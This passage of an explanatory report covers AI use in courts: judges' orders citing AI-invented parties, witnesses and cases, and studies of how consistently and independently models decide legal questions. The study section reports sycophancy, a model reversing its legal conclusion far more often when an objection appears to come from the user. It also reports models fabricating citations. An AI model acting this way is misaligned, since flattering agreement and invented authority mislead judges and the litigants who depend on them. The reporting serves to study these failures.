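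False authorities also burden the court and other litigants waiting for a hearing. Aycock could not decide the city's motion for judgment because the filings cited false authorities. Clients can suffer most, even if they had no part in the research. Feldman's client lost its case, and its remedy would now presumably be a malpractice suit against him, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Withers and the city both lost their lawyers. Aycock gave them 60 days to find new ones and warned Withers that she would dismiss his case if he neither found one nor chose to represent himself.

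False authorities can harm people without lawyers, whichever side cites them. Courts can penalize people who cite one in their own filings. In a Maine case in June 2023, the court dismissed a self-represented man's complaint and ordered him to pay the other side's fees and costs, according to Charlotin. When an opponent's brief cites a false authority, a person without a lawyer may have no affordable way to expose it. Free databases help, but they have gaps, so a tenant who can't find a case cited by a landlord's lawyer cannot be sure that the lawyer invented it.

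## What has gone wrong in judges' own decisions?

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal trial court for the Southern District of Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing House Bill 1193 until he could hear the matter properly. The new law barred public schools and universities from requiring diversity training and from promoting certain ideas about race and sex. Teachers, students, parents and organisations had sued, claiming that it violated their constitutional rights.

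Much of what the order said about the case was false. The table lists errors that a federal appeals court later found. It draws on *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) and *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

| What the order contained | What the appeal court found |
|---|---|
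| 11 plaintiffs, including the Mississippi Library Association | None had ever been a party |
| Two defendants, the commissioner of higher education and the state superintendent of education | Nobody had sued them in those roles |
| Four phrases quoted from the law, including "critical race theory" | None is in the law |
| Declarations (written testimony) from four people | The four are not in the record and "may not even exist" |
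| A claim that the law had already led three institutions to cancel diversity programmes | No evidence supported it |

The last error may be the most serious, because plaintiffs who want a restraining order must show that they face harm a later judgment could not repair. Cancelled programmes would have been evidence of such harm.

### The replacement and the explanation

The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day the court removed the order from the docket and substituted a corrected version dated 20 July. The state asked the court to restore the original and provide an explanation. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, Wingate relied on Rule 60(a), which lets federal judges correct clerical mistakes and oversights. He refused to restore the original, and Ropes & Gray, a law firm that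 tracks such orders, quotes his view that courts need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected".

The corrected order still cited an invented case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) identifies it as "Cousins v. School Bd. of City of Norfolk", supposedly a 1974 Fourth Circuit decision (503 F.2d 422). Like "Taylor v. Hott", it has plausible parts, since the Norfolk school board was the defendant in *Brewer*, a real Fourth Circuit desegregation case. Mississippi Today looked for Cousins in July 2025 and could not find it. On 18 August, Wingate nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case, and incorporated the corrected order into it by reference.

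Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate in October to ask whether he had used AI. Wingate (2025) replied through the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information from the docket, and that someone had then docketed an early draft by mistake. He said that by "clerical" he had meant that chambers failed to confirm some information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong.

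The checks failed one after another:

1. The clerk took text from Perplexity without comparing it properly with the list of parties, the law or the evidence.
2. The draft went onto the docket without the usual reviews, which include a citation-checking tool. Wingate's letter does not say whether he had read it.
3. Chambers removed the invented parties and testimony after the state complained, but left Cousins in.
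4. Nobody removed Cousins before the corrected order became part of the injunction.

Wingate's account covers the first two failures but not the others. If filing the wrong draft had been the only problem, the replacement should have been free of errors. His letter does not mention Cousins, although Mississippi Today had questioned it almost three months earlier. It is also unclear whether the clerk got Cousins from Perplexity, though the appeal court treated it as a hallucination.

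His new procedure would probably have caught it. A second clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it, which they can't do with a case that doesn't exist. The printouts would not expose an invented plaintiff or witness, so the second clerk would have to check the draft against the docket to catch those.

### What the Fifth Circuit decided

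The state appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. At the hearing, one judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction and sent the case back to a different trial judge. It had separate reasons for each step, though news headlines tended to conflate them.

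The panel vacated the injunction mainly because Wingate had misapplied the law. The plaintiffs were challenging whole provisions of the statute, not just their effect on particular people. For free-speech challenges of this kind, the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) requires the judge to work out everything a provision covers and then compare its unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones. The challenge succeeds only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the others. Suppose a statute banned both classroom discussion of racism and racial preferences in hiring. The first ban might violate the First Amendment while the second was lawful, so a judge who considered only the classroom would have skipped the comparison.

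Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, quotes the panel's complaint that Wingate treated this test as a formality. He thought it was enough that the plaintiffs had named programmes and books that were "arguably on the chopping block". The panel also found that he had the law on injunctions "completely backwards", as quoted in PJ Media's hostile commentary, *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026). A judge could have made all these mistakes without using a language model.

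AI mattered much more to the choice of a new judge, a step the Fifth Circuit calls extraordinary. The court has two tests for it, and the panel found that the case met both. Its first test has three factors, and The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reprints the reasoning:

- Would the judge find it hard to set aside views based on mistaken findings? The panel thought so, because Wingate had cut out the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. It added that embarrassment might tempt him to prove his first result right.
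- Would a new judge protect the appearance of justice? The panel said that sending the case back to the same judge would lower public esteem for the courts.
- Would the gain justify the duplicated work? The panel had already explained how to read the law, which would help the new judge.

Under the second test, the panel found that an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings (Dechert, *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026).

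The reasoning on the first factor is persuasive because it does not depend on knowing what the clerk or Wingate was thinking. Either the invented facts supported the order, and removing them left a gap that needed filling, or they did not, and Wingate could have said what did support it. The panel's suggestion that the court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda is more speculative, and Wingate describes a much narrower use of AI in his letter.

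Judge Jerry Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the final paragraph, which vacated the injunction and ordered the reassignment, so only two of the three judges endorsed the reasoning. A lawyer who cited the case as holding that a hallucination makes an injunction void would misrepresent it. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction on Wingate. *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the state could not enforce the blocked provisions immediately, because the plaintiffs still had time to ask for a rehearing.

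### An intern in New Jersey

Judge Julien Neals of the federal trial court in New Jersey withdrew an opinion on the same day that Wingate replaced his order. In the opinion, Neals had refused to dismiss shareholders' claim against the drug company CorMedix. ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the opinion misstated the outcomes of some cases and contained fake quotations from others. Most of the cases he cited were real.

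In his reply to Grassley, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure. His chambers already prohibited this, though not in writing. As in Mississippi, the draft went out before the usual review, and the losing side's lawyers found the errors. The ban did not prevent the errors, but a proper citation check might have caught them whether or not the intern had disclosed using ChatGPT.

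### Orders written by the winning side

Many American trial judges ask the winning party to draft the order. This saves time, and the judge can edit the draft before signing. But an invented authority in the lawyer's draft can pass directly into the judge's decision, even if nobody in chambers uses AI.

That appears to be what happened in *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the Georgia Court of Appeals decided in June 2025. A woman had asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, saying her husband had not properly notified her of the case. The judge refused in an order that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared and that relied on two non-existent cases. The lawyer did not verify the cases, the judge signed the order without looking them up, and the husband's side defended it on appeal after the wife had objected to the cases. The lawyer's brief cited 11 more invented or irrelevant cases, one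 of them to support a request for legal fees.

Unlike the Fifth Circuit, the appeal court vacated the order because of the invented cases. It also fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges thought the lawyer had probably used AI but could not be sure, and they could see that the order lacked legal support without knowing.

A similar problem reached the Georgia Supreme Court in an appeal against a murder conviction. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor that the order denying a new trial cited at least five non-existent cases, and that at least five other citations did not support the claims they were cited for. The prosecutor replied that someone had revised her proposed order, but Peterson pointed out that the non-existent cases were also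 in her earlier brief. The defence could therefore have challenged them before the judge ruled, and the trial court had two chances to check them.

### Incidents in other courts

Sometimes judges use the program themselves. Dechert describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two non-existent cases.

In an early case in Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which oversees judges, opened an inquiry in November 2023 into a federal judge in Acre whose decision cited invented precedents of the Superior Court of Justice. The losing side's lawyer had noticed the false citations. The judge blamed a staff member's mistake and a heavy workload.

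Indian judges have disagreed about what should follow when a judge relies on invented judgments. In 2025 a junior civil judge in Andhra Pradesh cited four non-existent judgments from an AI tool when rejecting objections in a property dispute. The state's High Court accepted that the judgments were false but upheld the order because it thought the result was legally correct. In February 2026 India's Supreme Court took up the matter and said that basing a decision on fake judgments would be misconduct, not merely an error. The High Court's approach spares the parties another hearing, but it leaves them with only one real decision, the High Court's, when the law entitled them to two.

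In October 2025 an Argentine appeal court annulled a robbery conviction because of how the judgment had been drafted, although it contained no invented authority. The trial judge, in Esquel in the province of Chubut, had sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison. He left in the written judgment a sentence, evidently from a chatbot, saying that the revised point IV was ready to copy and paste, without citations. If he had deleted it, the appeal judges might never have known that he had used a chatbot. They could not tell how much of the reasoning was his own, so they had no reliable account of why he had convicted, and they ordered a new trial before a different judge.

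### Judges who disclosed their use

In *VP Evans v HMRC*, decided in 2025 by the UK's First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), taxpayers wanted the tax authority to hand over documents. Judge Christopher McNall told the parties that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on the judiciary's own secure system, to summarise the papers, and had then checked the summary. He did not use it for legal research. He thought the task was suitable for AI because both sides had put their whole argument in writing and he did not have to decide whether any witness was honest. The parties could compare his account of their arguments with what they had written.

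The use was bolder in the case that led to judgment T-323 of 2024 of Colombia's Constitutional Court. A mother wanted her autistic son's health insurer to cover his treatment without charging fees. Judge Juan Manuel Padilla in Cartagena ruled for the boy in January 2023 and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the decision. One question was whether an autistic child is exempt from fees for therapy, which was close to the question he had to decide. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because he had reached a reasoned decision before he consulted the program. It also set rules for later cases.

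Padilla's disclosure let other people test the answers. Juan David Gutiérrez, a Colombian professor of public policy, put the same questions to ChatGPT and got different replies. But readers still have to trust Padilla about the order of events. His ruling shows what he asked and what ChatGPT answered, but not whether a "no" would have made him hesitate.

### Why an error in an order is different

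No opponent checks an order before the judge issues it. Afterwards, the loser has a reason to read it closely, but the winner has little reason to point out a flaw. To their credit, the plaintiffs in Mississippi did not oppose the state's request for corrections, but a newspaper, rather than either party, found the faulty citation to Cousins.

An order also takes effect at once, whereas a false case in a brief has no effect until it persuades a judge. Wingate's restraining order named officials whom nobody had sued, and it stopped Mississippi from enforcing a law while the order still contained imaginary witnesses. In a criminal case, the person affected by the order may be in prison.

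Other courts may then rely on the decision. Before Neals withdrew his opinion, shareholders suing another drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, had pointed it out to the judge in their own case. Wingate said he removed the first order because he did not want people without lawyers to cite it. His concern was reasonable, but a clear label saying that the court had replaced the order would have addressed it and kept the evidence public. Because he removed the order instead, the Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy to a later motion.

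Courts fine lawyers who file invented cases, but Rule 11 does not apply to judges. Robinson notes that the Fifth Circuit's remedy was to assign a new judge. That protects the parties from a judge who may be committed to his first answer, but they also have to start again.

### How many judges use these tools

Researchers at Northwestern University and their colleagues contacted a random sample of 502 federal judges for a survey published in 2026, and 112 (22%) replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and about 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use.

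A random sample is much better than a survey of known enthusiasts, but most of the judges did not answer. If none of the 390 who did not answer had used AI, the share of sampled judges who had used it would be about 14%, and if all of them had, about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who use AI may have been more willing than others to answer, or more reluctant after the Wingate and Neals letters.

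A 2025 survey by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts found much lower use in state and local courts. Of 443 judges and court staff, 17% said that their court was using generative AI. Both results can be right, because a judge may use a chatbot that the court has not adopted. Thomson Reuters sells AI research tools to courts. Neither survey measured how often AI use led to errors in orders. A judge may also be unaware that an intern used AI, as Neals was.

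### Judges made mistakes before AI

Defenders of AI in chambers can fairly reply that judges and clerks made mistakes before AI too. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008) the US Supreme Court barred the death penalty for raping a child, partly because few American jurisdictions allowed it. The majority said that federal law did not, but Congress had authorised it for the armed forces two years earlier. The justices, their clerks and the lawyers on both sides had all missed this. Judges also signed orders drafted by the winning side long before ChatGPT.

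The reply is strongest on who is to blame. Wingate called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight", and every American case here involved a person who should have checked and did not. The legal errors that led the Fifth Circuit to vacate his injunction may also have had nothing to do with AI.

Language models can make different kinds of errors from law clerks. A tired clerk may overlook a statute, copy a wrong page number or misread a holding, but is unlikely to invent four witnesses and their testimony by accident. Chambers built their checks around ordinary slips, and a reviewer who knows the clerk to be careful may not think to check whether the plaintiffs exist. A model also quickly produces rough drafts that look finished, which may help to explain how one reached the docket in Mississippi.

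Nobody seems to have compared error rates in orders before and after judges began to use AI, so careful use may prevent more mistakes than it causes. The Supreme Court's handling of its own mistake is still a useful comparison. After a blogger pointed out the military law, the losing side asked for a rehearing. The justices refused, but they amended the opinion openly and explained why the missing law did not change the result.

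## Do models decide cases consistently, and as judges do?

Even if a model's draft order contains no invented cases, quotations or witnesses, a judge still needs to know whether the result is sound and whether the model would reach it again for another person with the same case. Because hard cases have no agreed correct answer, researchers have compared models' decisions with those of judges, examiners and ordinary speakers, and with the same models' decisions on another run.

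### One appeal, given to judges and to a model

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared, using details that had no bearing on the law, and whether a precedent supported the trial court's decision or went against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect. The rate at which judges upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendants' personal traits.

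In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the same simulated appeal to GPT-4o and got the opposite pattern. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the sympathetic details did not, as with law students in the earlier experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges. They call it a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rule and ignores other considerations.

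*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 with materials from an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided a dispute over a car accident. GPT-5 always reached the result the law pointed to, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Some lawyers will take this as an argument for the model, because people in the same legal position should get the same result and a defendant cannot answer a consideration the judge never mentions. Others will say that strict rule-following misses much of what judges do. Judges notice when a rule produces a result its makers would not have wanted, and they sometimes limit or abandon a precedent for that reason, which lets courts correct bad precedents.

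The experiments do not settle this disagreement. The precedent in the war-crimes appeal was weak, so the judges could legitimately give it little weight. Only 31 judges took part, about 15 for each defendant, so a gap of 45 points has a margin of error of up to 35 points. The influence of sympathy is harder to defend, because the researchers chose details that should not have mattered. In the car-accident experiment, some judges applied a firm rule and others a flexible standard, which leaves room for more than one answer, so not every departure was a plain mistake.

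Both experiments also gave the model a tidy file containing the relevant law. A model that can follow a precedent it is given may still be poor at finding the right law, or at working out what that law requires in a messy dispute.

### An examination for adjudicators

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on this exam. They ran the tests after the human candidates had finished, applied the same time limits and did not see the questions in advance. Unlike the candidates, the models could search Polish legislation, commentary and past rulings.

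The first part was a test of 50 multiple-choice questions. In the second, candidates had two hours to write a judgment on a rejected bid. According to the answer key, the bidder should win, because the public buyer ought to have asked it to complete a faulty document before rejecting the bid. The official examiners marked the models' judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o, mark them using the same criteria and the answer key.

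| Model | Multiple-choice test | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 70% | 8 | 85 |

(Claude's low test score is partly a matter of speed. It answered only 30 questions before time ran out and got 20 of them right.)

The examiners gave all three models zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. Claude's order was largely correct, but the reasons given for it contradicted one another and cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 confused the contents of the bid with its supporting documents, so it decided an issue that the case did not raise. Its judgment still looked professional on a first reading, and the examiners worried that it would fool an inexperienced lawyer. When GPT-4o marked the judgments, it gave almost the same marks to the best one and to one that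 the examiners considered unintelligible, which suggests that using a model to check judgments would not prevent this.

Karp and colleagues summarise the results as 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. The 72% is close to the models' combined score on the multiple-choice test, where 92 of the 130 answers they submitted (about 71%) were right. The figure for legal reasoning fits the examiners' marks, since even GPT-4.1 earned only 30 of the 90 points for substance.

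The study covers a single written case and does not report the human candidates' marks. The examiners knew that models had written the judgments, although they denied that this affected their marking. Some of the failures came from the researchers' design. Their search system looked for similar wording, so it could return a provision from an unrelated statute, and they say working with more procurement lawyers would have helped. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

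The models did much better on narrow tasks with a checkable answer. On 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 answered 98.6% of yes-or-no questions correctly, such as whether the bidder had sent the buyer a copy of its appeal. An adjudicator has to check these points in every case, and Karp and colleagues think models could save a good deal of time on them if a person reviews the output.

The examiners cared more about the reasoning than about who won. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, has the same priority. It argues that a model may differ from the court because the case is ambiguous or the summary leaves something out, whereas sound reasons make a court's power legitimate. Agreement with the court doesn't show that a model reasoned well either, because a model that guesses in a dispute between two parties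 will agree with the court half the time.

### The same question, twenty times

Even a model whose reasoning satisfied an examiner might reach the opposite result on the next run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often this happens. They took 500 federal appeal court decisions in which one of the three judges had dissented, so that trained lawyers had already disagreed about the answer. They used OpenAI's o1 model to reduce each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with new names so that other models would not recognise the case. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words, with the temperature at zero and every other available setting chosen to reduce randomness.

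They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the real court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

In a smaller test on 50 of the questions, o1 was unstable on 28%, but its makers had fixed its temperature at 1, a setting where some variation is normal. The companies have since replaced all four models, and nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with current ones.

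The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Instability is therefore at best a weak sign that the law itself is unclear, and a court could not identify the difficult cases by checking where a single model is unstable.

A lawyer who compared pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one case about limits on commercial speech, the test was whether the restriction went further than necessary, and each model found that it did on some runs but not on others. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme liken this to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from office after he tossed a coin to resolve a custody dispute. The comparison is a little unfair because the model's answers include reasons, but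 those reasons also make its inconsistency harder to catch. An appeal court that read only one of the two answers would find an adequate explanation and could not know that the opposite answer had been just as likely.

The agreement rates provide little evidence about quality. The researchers had told o1 to present both sides with equal strength, so one would expect a score near 50%. They report margins of error of about one point, which would put two models slightly above chance and one below it. But those margins treat all 10,000 answers from a model as independent, and the 20 answers to each question are not. With 500 separate questions, the margin is closer to four points, and all three scores are hard to tell from guessing.

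### What a 10% flip rate would mean

The 10.6% for Claude differs from the chance that a second run would change the result, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose that a model favours the tenant in a certain eviction case on 90% of runs and the landlord on 10%. This is a flip rate of 10% per run. If two tenants bring identical cases, the chance that one wins and the other loses is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

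If a model rules for the tenant 90% of the time on the same facts, the chance that ten identical tenants do not all get the same result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 0.1¹⁰, or about 65%. Of a thousand such tenants, about a hundred would lose their homes for no reason found in the facts or the law.

Claude was more consistent than this on most questions and less consistent on a few. It gave the same answer in all 20 tries on 447 of the 500 questions. If its answers to the other 53 had typically split 14 to 6, two litigants with the same case from that group would have got different results 42% of the time. Averaged over all 500 questions, the chance would have been about 4.5%.

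Gemini's 50.4% can likewise come from small flip rates. If the rate were 3.4% on every question, half of the questions would show at least one differing answer in 20 tries. Gemini's actual results varied across questions, but many of its unstable questions did fall just short of full agreement. Predicting how a model will treat litigants therefore requires knowing how its answers split on each question, as well as how many questions had split answers.

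### The better advocate and the first to speak

Litigants with identical cases rarely file identical papers, and a judge should listen to their arguments without letting the more skilful lawyer decide the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 15 appeal cases with a dissent, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments of up to 300 words. In each trial, 20 "judges", which were models of various sizes and reasoning settings, received the facts and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

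Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, its identity should not matter to a judge who looks only at the merits. An advocate should then win half of its cases. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

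Every judge model favoured the stronger advocates. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger side won 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The table shows the results for the most unequal pair of advocates, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, and for two further tests with some of the judges.

| Judge model | Wins for the stronger advocate | Results that changed when the parties swapped order | Most common answer when nobody argued |
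|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 97% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (chat) | 90% | 16% | 92% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 72% |

GPT-5-nano changed its decision in more than half of the trials when Suttle and Lillis reversed only the order of the parties. It looks like the most independent judge in the first column because it could barely tell a strong argument from a weak one, which made it hard to persuade. Another test supports this explanation. When the judges were shown a single argument against their first decision, GPT-5-nano switched sides 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

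Some of the differences in the swapping test may be due to chance, because two runs can differ even when the parties stay in the same order. A model that gives its usual answer 92% of the time will give different answers in between 8% and 15% of pairs of runs, depending on how its inconsistency is spread across the cases. Gemini's 11% falls inside that range, so the order of the parties may not have affected it. For Claude, the same calculation gives at most 6%, well below the 18% that Suttle and Lillis observed. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs contained no arguments, but order does seem to influence some of the best models.

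A stronger argument may win for the legitimate reason that it contains better law, and Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this. They had an advocate model argue against a copy of itself that had also seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. But GPT-4o consistently did worst as an advocate before the judge models, while neither of two law graduates who compared the arguments considered it the weakest. The graduates are an uncertain guide, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, but the models were evidently responding to something the graduates did not value.

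When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the facts and only one side's argument, against its earlier result, it reversed that result in 11% of trials. The rate rose to 55% when the prompt also contained the model's earlier answer, so that the argument read as a user's objection. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. A judge or clerk who argues with a chatbot about a draft could therefore mistake its agreement for a second opinion. The effect is smaller when both sides argue, because there is then no single user to agree with.

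These models are more recent than the ones Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used, but their makers have replaced most of them too. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the study was finished. Fifteen cases is also a small sample. There is no comparable figure for human judges, though better lawyers presumably win more often before them too. Suttle and Lillis call for a comparison with human judges, and say that how much influence an advocate should have is ultimately a political question.

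### Asking a model what a word means

Judge Newsom proposes that judges consult models about the ordinary meaning of words, which is more modest than asking a model who should win. American judges often read a statute or contract as an ordinary speaker of English would. In *Snell*, the 2024 insurance case, a contractor had put an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden, and the parties disagreed about whether this was "landscaping". In *United States v. Deleon*, later that year, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court had to decide whether he had "physically restrained" the victim, which would lengthen his sentence. Newsom agreed with the result in each case and wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence. The models' answers did not decide either appeal.

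Newsom mainly argues that models learn from an enormous range of text, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and can therefore predict how people ordinarily use a word. They also take account of context, and anyone can consult them cheaply. By contrast, a judge can choose whichever dictionary suits the result, and a proper survey is slow and expensive. Newsom acknowledged that models hallucinate, that their training text under-represents some people's speech, and that a lawyer might shop for a convenient answer. In *Deleon* he asked three models the same question ten times each. The replies varied in wording but had a common core, and he thought ordinary people's answers would vary in much the same way. By then he was proposing models only as an aid alongside dictionaries and other tools.

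*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes, each of which about 30 American English speakers had judged in an earlier study. In one dispute, a policy covers water damage from a sudden flow from an "internal source", and a sculptor's cracked bathtub leaks paint through the floor. The researchers asked the models about coverage in nine wordings that sought the same information, such as "is she covered, yes or no", "no or yes", "is she not covered" and "do you disagree that she is covered".

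The models gave the same answer to all nine wordings of the question in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, three models gave the same answer for all 138 disputes, so they cannot have been responding to the facts.

Those headline results make the method look worse than it would be if a careful judge used it. Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most developed, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes, and it departed from its majority answer in about 18% of all queries. The wording also mattered. The plain question produced a minority answer in 9% of the combinations, while the "do you disagree" question, which few judges would ask, did so in 61%. People find such questions confusing too, and because the human participants saw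 only one form of question, nobody knows how consistent they would have been across nine.

Still, a party can choose wording to seek a favourable answer, a danger Newsom recognised. His repeated queries in *Deleon* could not reveal it because he used the same words each time.

The other test compared the models' answers with people's, and GPT-4's matched best. With the most favourable wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, its probabilities predicted the majority view in 83% of the disputes. Always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. GPT-4 gave a probability close to 100% that the sculptor's policy covered the paint, but only 17% of people thought it did.

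Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six cases far too many for a court. They describe a study by Eric Martínez, who found a similar rate but drew the opposite conclusion. He compared the answers of judges, lawyers, laypeople and models on disputes from American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concludes that models can track the ordinary view at least as well as the courts do. If he is right, rejecting the model for its errors would mean relying on a judge who makes as many. But his argument depends on using the model under controlled conditions, which are absent when a party chooses the prompt.

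GPT-4 is no longer a current model. Purushothama and colleagues report that Petersen and colleagues ran a follow-up with GPT-5. With reasoning switched on, its answers were fairly steady across wordings but still did not match people's answers well. Answers can become steadier without becoming more accurate, which could make the wrong ones more convincing.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) offers a more favourable comparison. Using data from an experiment by Jonathan Choi, it reports that answers from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were between 19.7 and 24.1 percentage points away from the average human response. A typical person was 21 to 23 points away from the same average.

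So a model did about as well as one person picked at random. That is respectable, but worse than Newsom's argument would lead us to expect, since he reasoned that the enormous training data would capture how people in general speak. Chief Justice John Roberts once remarked in court that a poll of 100 ordinary speakers might be the most useful way to settle such questions. If one person's answer is typically 22 points from the average, the mean answer of 100 independent people would typically be only about two points away.

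Asking several models, as Newsom did, is a poor substitute for such a poll. *Generative Gap Filling* finds that people disagree with one another much more than models do, even when the models come from different companies and the prompts vary. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports the same pattern for 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers broadly followed people's but varied much less. On a question about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in 94% of comparisons. A judge who saw three models agree might conclude that a word's meaning is plain when ordinary speakers are divided about it. Whether a word is plain or ambiguous can decide a case, because courts have special rules for ambiguous contracts and criminal statutes.

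### How much judges disagree

Defenders of models can point out that outcomes in human courts also depend on which judge hears the case. In a study that Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported in 1974, 50 federal judges in and around New York proposed sentences for the same 20 offenders from identical files. In one extortion case the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, found large differences in real asylum decisions. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The judges heard different applicants, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

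The 500 questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used allow a rough comparison. One judge in three dissented in each of the original cases. If judges in general would split two to one on such a case, two litigants with identical claims before different single judges would get different results

2 × ⅔ × ⅓ = 44%

of the time. The illustrative figure for Claude 3.5 on the same questions was about 4.5%. By this measure the model is far more consistent than the bench, even if the guess about how its answers split is badly wrong. The comparison flatters the model somewhat, because the researchers chose cases on which judges had disagreed, and appeal judges agree in most cases.

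It also compares variation in one model's answers with disagreement between different people. If two courts used different models, their results would vary more, as they do between human judges. Any two of the three models gave different answers to these questions in 21% to 30% of comparisons. A court that moved to a new version of its model might see its results change by a similar amount overnight, with no new statute or precedent. If every court used the same model, this variation would largely disappear, but a mistake in the model would affect every litigant in the same position. A harsh or eccentric human judge affects only the cases he or she hears.

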